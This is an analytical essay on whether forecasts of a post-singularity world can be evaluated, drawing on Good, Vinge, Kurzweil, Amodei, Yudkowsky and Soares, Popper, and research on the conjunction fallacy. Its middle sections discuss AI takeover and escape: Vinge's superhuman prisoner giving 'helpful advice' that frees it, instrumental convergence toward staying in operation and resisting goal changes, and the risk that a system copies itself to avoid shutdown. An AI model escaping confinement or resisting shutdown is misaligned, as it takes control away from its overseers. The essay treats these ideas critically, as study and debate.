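# Forecasts of the world after an AI singularity: whether they can be evaluated, and the comparison with religious end-times belief

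## What does a singularity forecast claim?

The technological singularity is a supposed period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too deep to foresee by ordinary means. Writers took the word from mathematics, where it means the point at which a model breaks down, and from astrophysics, where it means the centre of a black hole. Some writers predict only that such a period is coming. Others describe the world that follows, in which ageing or scarcity has ended, people have merged with machines, or humans have died out. The two predictions need different evidence, although the same author often makes both within a page.

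### From Good to Kurzweil

The expectation that machines would overtake people is about as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage (Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012).

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for this expectation in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The paper begins with the claim that humanity's survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one than any human engineer could. Its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good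 called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and he expected it to transform society "in an unimaginable way".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman minds. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) traces the word to John von Neumann, who, according to a colleague, had spoken of technical progress approaching a singularity beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind. He himself considered superhuman minds the essence of the singularity, and he named four routes to it: computers that wake up as superhuman minds, large networks that do the same, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement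 of the human intellect. He wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He also quoted Good's proviso that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vinge did not expect it to be docile, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

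In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). According to Penguin's summary of the later book, by 2045 people will connect their brains directly to AI and increase their intelligence a millionfold. Kurzweil's singularity would therefore change people as much as machines. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) warned that the word covers two very different scenarios. In one, artificial superintelligence emerges separately from people and may threaten their existence. In the other, people use technology to enhance themselves and overcome disease, ageing and hunger. Eden blamed much of the confusion in the public debate on mixing the two.

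### Three meanings of one word

Eden's distinction concerns who becomes superintelligent, but writers also disagree about what makes the period a singularity. Yudkowsky (2007), the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a moderate core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. In the strong version, change follows smooth, usually exponential curves, and forecasters can use them to estimate when specific technologies, including AI, will arrive.

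Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a limit to foresight. Yudkowsky calls this meaning the event horizon, after the boundary around a black hole. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about the world after a superhuman intelligence appears, because knowing what it would do requires being at least as intelligent.

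In Good's and Yudkowsky's sense, the singularity is an intelligence explosion. Intelligence has always been the source of technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. This continues until it produces superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. If the average is 0.9, a single improvement leads to about nine more in total before the process dies out. If it is 1.1, the process keeps growing until something outside it, such as a physical limit, stops it.

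Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, someone might predict the year 2099 by extending the present curve of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. On the strong view about foresight, nobody can do this, because it would require outguessing a superior mind. On the strong view of the intelligence explosion, the curve is wrong, because progress will speed up once machines do the research. Yudkowsky belonged to one of the schools he was classifying, but their strong claims conflict whichever school is right.

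The meaning a forecaster chooses also limits what they can predict. Anyone who holds the strong view about foresight cannot consistently describe the world after a singularity. Believing in an intelligence explosion commits a forecaster to a claim about speed, but not yet to any claim about what a superintelligence would do with its lead. Only accelerating change provides a method for making dated descriptions, and both rival schools expect that method to fail just when the descriptions become interesting.

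Eden was less troubled by the disagreement. He concluded that all careful accounts share three features: superintelligence, acceleration, and discontinuity, meaning a break in human history. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses, accepts the first two but sees no special break. The shared features give the word "singularity" a coherent meaning, but they describe only the transition to the new period. Establishing all three would not show whether anyone fares well afterward.

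More recent work on the intelligence explosion has the same focus. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* is more exact than Good about how the process might start and how fast it might go. It distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology and chip production respectively. The software loop has the shortest delays and will probably be the first to run without people, whereas chip production can't expand until new factories are built. An explosion could therefore run on software alone, on software and chip technology, or on all three.

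### Arrival claims and aftermath claims

An arrival claim is about whether or when a singularity happens, and an aftermath claim is about what the world is like afterward. Kurzweil makes an arrival claim when he gives a year for human-level AI, and an aftermath claim when he expects most consumer goods to be free.

A forecaster may have evidence that a singularity will arrive but none about what will follow. Vinge, for example, supported his forecast of arrival with several decades of steady improvement in computer hardware. This evidence could have gone against him, and he described how: hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed to keep improving it. But when he asked what would happen a month or two after the event, he admitted that he had "only analogies to point to". He still described possible outcomes, including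 physical extinction, humanlike minds serving as components of larger systems, and, if people's most extravagant hopes came true, immortality and selves that can copy themselves and merge. The hardware trend is not evidence for any of these outcomes over the others.

Two forecasters can share a trend and disagree about the outcome, and the trend alone cannot show which of them is right. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose *Mind Children* (1988) was Vinge's source for the hardware trend, reasoned from the falling price of computing power, as Kurzweil does. But Moravec concluded that machines would displace humanity, whereas Kurzweil concludes that people will merge with them.

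What happens after a singularity would depend on what the new systems aim at, who controls them, what physics and biology allow, and how governments and markets respond. Some of this is already known. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out that cells and animals grow at their own pace, so even a very intelligent system would have to wait for its experiments. This is evidence about how fast cures could come, but not about who would receive them.

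Aftermath claims also differ in form. "If such systems arrive, most cancer will disappear within ten years" is conditional, so a late arrival wouldn't make it false. "Most cancer will disappear by 2040 because of AI" also predicts that the systems will arrive in time, and is false if they don't.

By late 2026 the argument about whether a singularity would arrive had changed, because several of the people who build the systems said that it was already here. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said so in July 2026, as did Elon Musk. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke more cautiously of its foothills. All four have a commercial interest in the matter, and they may not mean the same thing by the word. Altman described one continuous exponential curve with no decisive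 tipping point, which leaves out the discontinuity that Eden found in every careful account. Researchers had earlier been far more divided. In a 2017 survey of machine-learning authors, 29 per cent thought the intelligence-explosion argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. Those answers predate today's systems and are weak evidence of opinion now. If Altman and Clark are right, forecasts of the aftermath no longer face the objection that a singularity may never happen, but there is still no more reason to believe one forecast over another.

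### Four descriptions of the aftermath

Claims about the aftermath vary widely, and Moravec's is among the starkest. He foresaw a "postbiological" world in which humanity has given way to its artificial offspring. He reasoned that human culture, which once needed human bodies to carry it, is increasingly stored in machines, and that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of them to the next and human DNA has lost the competition. He gave dates for humanlike machines, but for the takeover he wrote only "sooner or later". *Mind Children* opens, as Kirkus Reviews quotes it, with the belief that robots of human intelligence will be common within fifty years. Moravec (1998), in the *Preface* to a later book, recalled that he had expected humanlike performance from ten-thousand-dollar computers in forty years.

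Kurzweil gives the most complete timeline. By 2029, according to Picciano in *New Book*, AI will be better than all humans at every skill. In the 2030s, solar power will dominate the energy supply, most consumer goods will be free, and tiny robots will travel through the capillaries to the brain and link it to the cloud. According to Next Big Idea Club's *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, people who look after their health will reach "longevity escape velocity" between 2029 and 2035, meaning that medicine will add more than a year to life expectancy for every year that passes. The first person to live to 1,000 may already be alive, according to Nautilus's *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024).

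In 2005 Kurzweil wrote that people would "live as long as we want", a phrase quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter that shares Amodei's title. Later, when the presenter of Science Friday recalled his idea that people might live forever, Kurzweil replied that this was not exactly his claim and that he meant escape velocity. The two claims differ because a person's risk of death would still add up over centuries even if it stopped rising with age.

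Nearly all of this detail falls before 2045, when Kurzweil's own singularity begins. For that year he still gives a mechanism, which Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer* describes as layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* also quotes him as saying that minds will be extended "many millions-fold". It is much less clear what life would then be like, and Penguin's summary says only that consciousness will expand "in ways we can barely imagine". On the wider definition, though, the free goods and longer lives he predicts already belong to the world after the singularity, because he expects machines to have surpassed people by 2029.

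Amodei sets the arrival question aside and starts a clock. It begins with "powerful AI", which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He asks what happens in the next five to ten years. His argument for biology has several steps:

- roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing, drives perhaps half of all progress;
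- a small number of very capable researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have, which suggests that talent is the scarce input;
- far more talent could therefore raise the rate tenfold or more;
- experiments take time and some must follow others, which makes him very sceptical of a century's progress in a single year, though he is open to a thousand years' worth in five to ten.

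Amodei's main guess is that AI will bring fifty to a hundred years of biological progress in five to ten. He bases his lifespan estimate on the twentieth century, when life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75. A second doubling would bring it to 150, though he concedes in a note that nobody might be able to confirm such a doubling within the period. He is less confident about economics and politics than about biology. He calls growth of 20 per cent a year in poor countries a "dream scenario", sees no strong reason why AI should favour peace or democracy, and thinks nobody has yet pictured well how people will earn a living. The whole essay describes a world in which everything goes right.

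In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares forecast that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. They give no date, and they offer their story of how such a system might defeat humanity as an illustration. They think the outcome is easier to foresee than the route or the timing.

| Text | The world afterwards | How specific | Date | Limits the author sets |
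|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, *Mind Children* (1988) | Self-improving machines carry on human culture in place of people | A direction of change, without figures | None for the takeover; human-level robots common by about 2038 | Sees the road ahead "only dimly" |
| Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) | People merged with AI, ageing solved, little scarcity | Named technologies up to 2045, little beyond | 2029, the 2030s, 2045 | Claims escape velocity, which is less than living forever |
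| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | Most disease and mental illness cured, faster growth in poor countries | Figures for health and growth, few for work or government | Five to ten years after powerful AI, possibly as early as 2026 | Calls his forecasts guesses; sets mind uploading outside the period |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | No human beings left alive | Exact about the outcome, open about the route | None | Applies only if someone builds superintelligence by methods like today's |

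Two of the four forecasts end with humanity no longer in charge, or gone. Moravec denied that this was oblivion and described the machines as heirs, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want to prevent it. A claim about the aftermath can therefore include a value judgement as well as a description, and evidence for the description does not settle the value judgement.

### The religious vocabulary

Readers have long compared such forecasts to religious belief. Yudkowsky complained in 2007 of a fourth, useless meaning of "singularity", in which people gather that some nerds expect something huge and unspecified, and dismiss it as "geek religion". Eden records the more famous jibe, "the rapture of the nerds". The comparison uses four terms from the study of religion. Eschatology is teaching about the final events of history and the final state of humanity. Apocalypticism is the belief that a revealed,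 imminent rupture will replace the present order with a new one. Millennialism is the belief that a collective age of perfection is coming on earth, whether through catastrophe or gradual progress. The rapture, in some Protestant teaching, is the sudden taking up of believers to heaven around the end times.

Some forecasters use religious language, and not always as a joke. Good wrote that humanity would probably build its "deus ex machina" in its own image, and Vinge ended with the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown human comprehension. But Amodei objects to public figures who talk about the world after AI like prophets leading their people to salvation, and he thinks it is dangerous to view practical technological goals in religious terms.

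## Can anyone know what follows a singularity?

Vinge encountered the limit to foresight while writing fiction, before he wrote about it as a forecaster. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work that Yudkowsky largely wrote, quotes Vinge's account of an early attempt to write a story about a mind greater than ours. The editor John Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993 Vinge thought that science fiction writers were facing an "opaque wall" across the future. In his view, they had once set their wildest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon led to the unknowable.

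### The argument from smarter minds

Vinge asserts the limit in his essay more than he argues for it. The reasoning is easiest to follow in chess, the example used in Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*. IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

1. Suppose a spectator could predict exactly what Deep Blue would play in every position.
2. The spectator could then play those moves, and would do at least as well as Deep Blue.
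3. Deep Blue plays better than the spectator, so the spectator cannot predict all its moves.
4. The same goes for any mind that is better than ours at choosing actions, in any field.
5. After a singularity, minds better than ours will decide what happens.
6. So nobody now can predict what will happen after a singularity.

The argument holds through the fourth step, with two small exceptions. First, in a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best play, so a cleverer player would not surprise them. Second, a reader of Arbital's entry points out that someone with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's program by hand and find every move. But nobody could do this in the time available, and the principle is about what people can foresee without a machine's help.

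The fifth and sixth steps are much weaker. Superior minds would not decide everything, because they would be subject to the same physics as everyone else. The last step also moves from what a mind will do to what will happen as a result, and one can be much more predictable than the other.

Vinge wrote that the singularity is a point where "our models must be discarded", but he also made several predictions about what would follow. He expected networks of extremely high bandwidth, and he expected the most advanced minds to communicate at varying speeds, far beyond those of speech or writing. He also argued that anyone who lives indefinitely will have to keep growing mentally, because after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would resemble a tape loop.

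The claim that a mind of fixed capacity would eventually repeat itself is compatible with the limit, because it concerns what immortality would involve and requires no guess about what a superior mind would choose. The claim about networks is an ordinary forecast, so the limit applies to it. Vinge himself gives the reason for doubt. He distinguishes weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running faster, from strong superhumanity, a better kind of mind, and remarks that a dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. Yet he thinks the best guesses about the aftermath come from thinking about strong superhumanity, even though his comparison puts humans in the dog's position.

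The astrophysicist Piet Hut draws a stricter conclusion from physics in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017). An early model of the atom had electrons circling the nucleus like planets, but calculations showed that they should radiate away their energy and crash into it in far less than a second. Physicists took this singularity as a sign that the model was wrong and spent decades building quantum theory. Hut concludes that a singularity in a model is a hint that new laws will set in, and that we can learn nothing more from it.

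### Predicting the result without the moves

The main reply to Vinge is that people can often predict where a process will end without predicting its steps. Yudkowsky's example in *Belief in Intelligence* is a lift to the airport in an unfamiliar city. The passenger doesn't know whether the driver will turn left or right at the next junction, but is confident of getting to the airport. They need to know only that the driver wants to get there, drives competently and knows the city.

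Chess ratings put numbers on this. The Elo system predicts a player's expected score, E, from the difference in rating, d:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If a player is 400 points stronger than the opponent, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−1)), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games, the stronger player should score about 91 points, for instance by winning 82 and drawing 18. At a difference of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings or positions, so no one can use it to predict individual moves.

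Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this state of mind, in which people become less sure of an agent's exact actions, but more sure of the outcome, as its ability grows. The entry rejects the idea that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own. It uses a thought experiment to show that confidence about the outcome is real knowledge and does not come from guessing the moves. Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's moves, an opponent assigns a probability to every legal option. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with those same probabilities. The opponent has identical expectations about the two programs' next moves, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. An unexpected move from Deep Blue probably exploits something the opponent missed, whereas an unexpected move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

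Vinge used the same kind of reasoning to argue that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He asks the reader to imagine being confined by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years, he thinks, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. His argument does not need to specify the advice, but it does assume that the prisoner wants to get out.

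### What the reply takes for granted

That assumption about the prisoner is also the weakest part of the chess comparison. Elo's formula works because both players are trying to win. If a grandmaster plays a child and might want the child to win, the grandmaster's rating no longer predicts the result. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* makes a similar point with a thermostat. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature indefinitely without knowing when the heating will switch on, but someone who hasn't seen the setting can predict only that the temperature will be steady.

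Playing chess well does not reveal a wider goal either. *Chess bots do not have goals* argues that many different goals would produce the same winning moves on a chessboard, and that few of them would look like trying to win anywhere else. One reply is that the worry is about broadly trained systems, not chess programs. This is fair, but then an observer cannot infer such a system's goals from anything as simple as the rules of chess.

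Chess also has a fixed starting position and a long record of results. A rating summarises games that people and programs have already played, and a superintelligence would have no such record. In *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, an amateur describes beating a modern version of Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, when it had to start without its queen. How much a superior mind could achieve would likewise depend on what it started with. The board also limits what either player can do. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might play, but does know that it won't upset the board. There is no such guarantee outside chess, which makes a superior opponent more dangerous and its behaviour harder to foresee.

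The world may also be harder to steer than a game of chess. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* discusses two writers, Anderson and Lawrence, who argue that complex surroundings limit how far ahead any mind can predict, and so how useful extra intelligence would be. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, by the research group AI Impacts, gives a precise example. Each bounce off a disk multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5^12, or roughly 244 million, enough to turn an atom-sized error into one the size of the disk. No amount of intelligence would help, because nobody can measure the ball's position more finely than the size of an atom.

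We don't yet know how much of politics or economics is as hard to predict as pinball. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* notes that AI forecasters have come close to the best human ones and will soon either pull far ahead or level off, which would suggest a limit on how predictable the events themselves are. Even if that limit is low, an agent can often reach its goal without seeing far ahead. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm without a weather forecast by turning on the heat whenever the temperature drops.

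### Easy and hard predictions

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for human extinction on the difference between predicting steps and predicting results. On their book's website, under the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they answer that nobody at their level could foresee Stockfish's moves, but anybody could foresee that it would win. In the book they call the first kind of prediction a hard call and the second an easy call, and they count a superintelligence's defeat of humanity as an easy call. Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* lists the easy calls in the book, including a 1975 prediction that future chess programs would not throw away their queens. One easy call on the list failed, since anyone would have expected Vesna Vulović to die when her plane crashed in 1972, but she survived.

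The book's examples fall into two groups. Stockfish wins because it steers towards a known goal. The predictions that an ice cube will melt in hot water and that a lottery ticket will lose are safe because nearly all the possible paths lead to the same result, even with nothing steering towards it. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what a superintelligence would want, so the chess example supports only their claim that it would get what it wanted. To predict extinction, they need an argument like the one about the ice cube, in which almost any goal would lead to extinction. *The problem* (2025), from MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, makes that argument, claiming that most of the goals such a system could have would be very bad for people and that most of the states of the world it might aim for would leave no room for human life.

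The argument then depends on how one counts goals. There is no agreed rule for doing this, as there is for counting lottery tickets or arrangements of molecules. Developers also do not pick goals at random, since training favours some over others. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training does not deliver the goals its designers have in mind. In their example, which Quirk retells, evolution shaped people to seek out nourishing food and produced a love of ice cream, which nobody watching their ancestors would have predicted. MIRI also warns against reasoning that good outcomes must be as likely as bad ones because we are ignorant of the details. That is correct, but ignorance does not show that bad outcomes are overwhelmingly likely either. The ice-cream example is evidence that training can miss its target, but little evidence of how far.

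Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less convinced that it would certainly choose to, or that it would fail to serve its makers. He also thinks the comparison with ice and hot water suggests the certainty of a natural law, which the argument does not justify. He would still rather nobody built one, because even a prediction that is far from certain can be a reason to stop.

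### Popper on future knowledge

Another argument against long-range forecasts does not depend on superior minds. The philosopher Karl Popper made it in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the belief that history follows laws or patterns that make its future predictable.

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
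3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second step has the same logic as Vinge's argument about chess. If people could say today exactly what they will discover tomorrow, they would already have discovered it. Popper thought this held for any predictor, including calculating machines, so a superintelligence could not foresee its own later discoveries either. His argument also applies if people become the superior minds by merging with machines, which Kurzweil might hope is a way around Vinge's argument. Merging would not let anyone know in 2026 what they will find out in 2045.

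Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI*, argues that Kurzweil's exponential laws are a form of historicism, replacing the laws of history that Popper attacked. He objects to futurists' claim that their predictions are scientific, but leaves open whether the predictions are true. Popper insisted on a related distinction between laws, which hold everywhere, and trends, which last only as long as the conditions behind them do.

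However, the argument has the same gap as Vinge's. It rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but someone can predict that a discovery will be made without making it. One of the easy predictions on Quirk's list, from 2006, is that superintelligence would be able to work out how certain proteins fold. Nobody had a method for this at the time, and AI systems well short of superintelligence have since found one.

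Popper left room for two kinds of prediction. The first is conditional. A theory may state that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, as theories in economics do. He called the second kind technological prediction, in contrast to prophecy. Announcing that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy in his sense, because nobody can prevent it. Saying how a shelter must be built to withstand a typhoon is a technological prediction, which engineers make routinely.

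In *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity*, the philosopher Mark Silcox places talk of a singularity on the border between technological prediction and prophecy. Its believers see the singularity both as something that human ingenuity will build, which invites prediction, and as proof of a permanent limit on human reason, which leaves room only for prophecy. Silcox then discusses the novels of Iain M. Banks and a short story by Bruce Sterling. He concludes that imagining life alongside intellectually superior machines calls for even more scepticism about our grasp of our own history than Popper allowed for.

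Individual forecasts also fall on different sides of Silcox's border. "If people want to be able to shut down a system that is cleverer than they are, they must prevent it from copying itself elsewhere" is a technological prediction that people can examine now. Kurzweil's forecast that people will connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s depends on inventions that do not yet exist and on millions of people wanting them. "People will use AI to cure most cancers" falls somewhere between the two, because it predicts discoveries without specifying them.

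### Is the limit new?

The computer scientist Nick Szabo thinks Vinge's limit on prediction is ordinary. He argues that if a singularity is a point past which people cannot predict, then the stock market is a continuous singularity, and so is most of the weather. Futurists were also bad at predicting long before anyone worried about superintelligence.

A reader of Szabo replied that markets and weather are unpredictable within a known range, whereas Vinge claimed that after a singularity nobody would know even the range. Nobody can predict tomorrow's share prices, but investors know roughly how much shares gain over decades and that crashes are more common than a bell curve would suggest. Climate scientists' forecasts of warming differ by only a few degrees.

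Szabo has better examples, though. Hardly anyone in the 1440s imagined a society in which most people could read, and few in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution. Both were changes in kind, and they happened without a superhuman mind. If Szabo is right, predicting the aftermath of a singularity is an extreme case of the old difficulty of predicting social change. Detailed descriptions of that aftermath would then share the weaknesses of every other long-range forecast about society, but the claim that nothing at all can be known would be weaker too. A well-informed person in the 1440s could not have described a literate society, but could have said with confidence that its members would still need to eat and that cheaper books would find more buyers.

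### Which claims have most behind them

The same approach works for claims about the aftermath. They can be roughly ordered by how much they depend on what superior minds will choose or discover. The less a claim depends on this, the less force the arguments of Vinge and Popper have against it.

Physical limits are the first constraint on what could follow a singularity. Szabo points out that no exponential growth can last forever, because nothing travels faster than light, so the amount of matter within reach can grow at most with the cube of time. A sphere expanding at the speed of light grows a billionfold in volume between the first year and the thousandth. Anything that doubles every year grows that much in thirty years. Only new physics could overturn this limit, but the limit rules out very little of practical interest. The physicist Seth Lloyd's estimates of the ultimate limits to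 computing are far enough above the capacity of present machines to allow many more doublings.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping their goals from being changed. This is called **instrumental convergence**. Arbital illustrates it with an alien machine of unknown purpose. An engineer who found superconducting cables inside could tell that they carried electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for.

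Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of the idea for simplified mathematical models in 2021. In a toy case, one action leads to a single end state and another keeps three others open. If an agent is equally likely to prefer any of the four, the action that keeps three open is the better choice three times out of four. The result supports the expectation that a capable agent will tend to keep its options open. It does not show that an agent would take over the world, which would also require far-reaching goals, the means to succeed, and no easier way to achieve those goals. Nobody knows whether the toy case's assumption that all end states are equally likely to be preferred is even roughly true of the goals that training produces.

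**Economic regularities** have a much better record than instrumental convergence, which is largely a theory about systems that do not exist yet. They rank lower here because they assume more about the world after a singularity, namely that property, exchange and competition survive. If those survive, competition should push the price of anything easy to copy towards the cost of another copy, and whatever stays scarce should become relatively more valuable. This supports Kurzweil's expectation that many goods will become much cheaper, but not his expectation that most will be free, because producing goods takes land, energy and materials, which would still have a price.

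Forecasts about **particular institutions and ways of life** have the least support, because the outcomes depend on who controls the new systems, what people come to want, and ideas nobody has had yet. Examples include Kurzweil's robots in the capillaries, Vinge's selves that merge and divide, and any account of how people will spend their days once machines do the work.

Many forecasts combine several kinds of claim. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists challenges that an intelligence explosion could bring, including new weapons of mass destruction, races to seize resources beyond the Earth, autocracies that rely on AI, and digital beings that deserve moral consideration. Physics and shared incentives support the forecast of a race for resources in space, provided that several rivals remain. The forecast of autocracy rests partly on an incentive, since a ruler whose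 machines do the policing needs fewer willing subordinates, but whether any country becomes an autocracy also depends on its laws and on who holds power when the machines arrive. Whether digital beings would deserve moral consideration is partly an ethical question, which no forecast of technology can answer.

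## What does added detail do to a forecast's probability?

Kurzweil's forecast for the 2030s combines several claims, including brains linked to the cloud, abundant solar power and free consumer goods. Any of these could come true without the others. Each added claim makes the whole forecast less likely to be right, though it may make the future he describes easier to picture.

### Multiplying the steps

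Under the conjunction rule, "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone. Every future in which people live to 150 and no longer work is also a future in which people live to 150. The rule holds whether or not the two events influence each other.

The chain rule gives the exact figure:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The vertical bar means "given". The second term is the probability of B if A has happened, and the third is the probability of C if both have happened.

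If a forecast has ten steps, and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before, the probability that all ten happen is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. At 90 per cent per step, it is about 35 per cent. A forecaster who wants to be 90 per cent sure of all ten steps needs to be about 99 per cent sure of each.

A forecast of the world after a singularity can come true only if the singularity happens. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of a singularity by 2045, and a 50 per cent chance that, if it comes, it will have ended ageing by 2060. The chance of both is 30 per cent. If the forecaster adds that nearly everyone will be able to afford the treatment, and thinks this has a 50 per cent chance if the first two things happen, the chance of all three falls to 15 per cent.

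Researchers might also end ageing without a singularity. If the chance of that is 5 per cent when no singularity comes, the probability of a cure by any means is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 32 per cent. A conditional forecast such as Amodei's leaves out the probability of arrival, so readers who want to know what will happen have to supply it themselves.

### Why the longer story convinces

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether professionals follow the conjunction rule. They questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet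 Union would invade Poland and the two powers would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. Both groups used a nine-point scale from less than 0.01 per cent to 50 per cent or more.

The average estimate was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the suspension together. (These are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few very high answers.) The forecasters rated the more detailed outcome more than three times as likely, although it could not happen without the simpler one. They made a smaller error of the same kind about oil, giving a 30 per cent fall in American consumption a probability of 0.22 per cent on its own and 0.36 per cent when combined with a dramatic rise in prices.

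An invasion of Poland would have been a good reason to break off relations. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. The probability of the effect given the cause may be high even when the cause is very unlikely, and that high probability raises people's estimate of the chance that both will happen.

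Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They told students that a health survey had picked a man at random, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option was chosen by 58 per cent of the students without statistical training. When the second option instead said that a different, unrelated man was over 55, which could not help explain the heart attack, only 29 per cent made the error. They also found that in questions about crime, naming a motive tended to raise the estimate when the motive was plausible but not obvious, and a good scenario writer supplies many causes of this kind.

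The Istanbul experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth. No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. Those who read only about the suspension may have rated its probability too low because they didn't think of Poland. Similarly, a reader may dismiss the claim that people will lose control of AI because no route to it comes to mind. Reading about a plausible route is then a good reason to raise the estimate for the general claim, but the route can't be more probable than the claim itself.

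Tversky and Kahneman also found ways to reduce the error. When they asked students for percentages in another version of the health question, 65 per cent gave the combination a higher figure than heart attacks alone. This fell to 31 per cent when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25 per cent when they estimated numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11 per cent with both changes. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins discusses the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's stronger claim that many such biases disappear when people reason with frequencies. Collins has some sympathy for Gigerenzer's approach, but less for his wish to overturn the original findings. Frequencies are harder to use for a singularity, because there are no past cases to count.

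In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies the Istanbul result to futurists and asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. The statistician Donoho (2023) makes a similar complaint about both hopeful and catastrophic forecasts in *Data Science at the Singularity*. He thinks Kurzweil reached his forecast by stacking speculations, and that the links in stories of AI destroying humanity are vague. He makes both remarks in passing and does not estimate the probability of any link.

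### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky has also warned against the opposite mistake, which he calls the **multiple-stage fallacy**. Someone who wants a claim to look unlikely can split it into many steps, give each a moderate probability and multiply. Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, quotes Yudkowsky's diagnosis in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016):

- People forget to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. Even those who remember find it hard to change their minds enough about a success they have only imagined.
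- They overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so some of the steps they list are unnecessary.
- They avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent, so a long enough list will make anything look unlikely.

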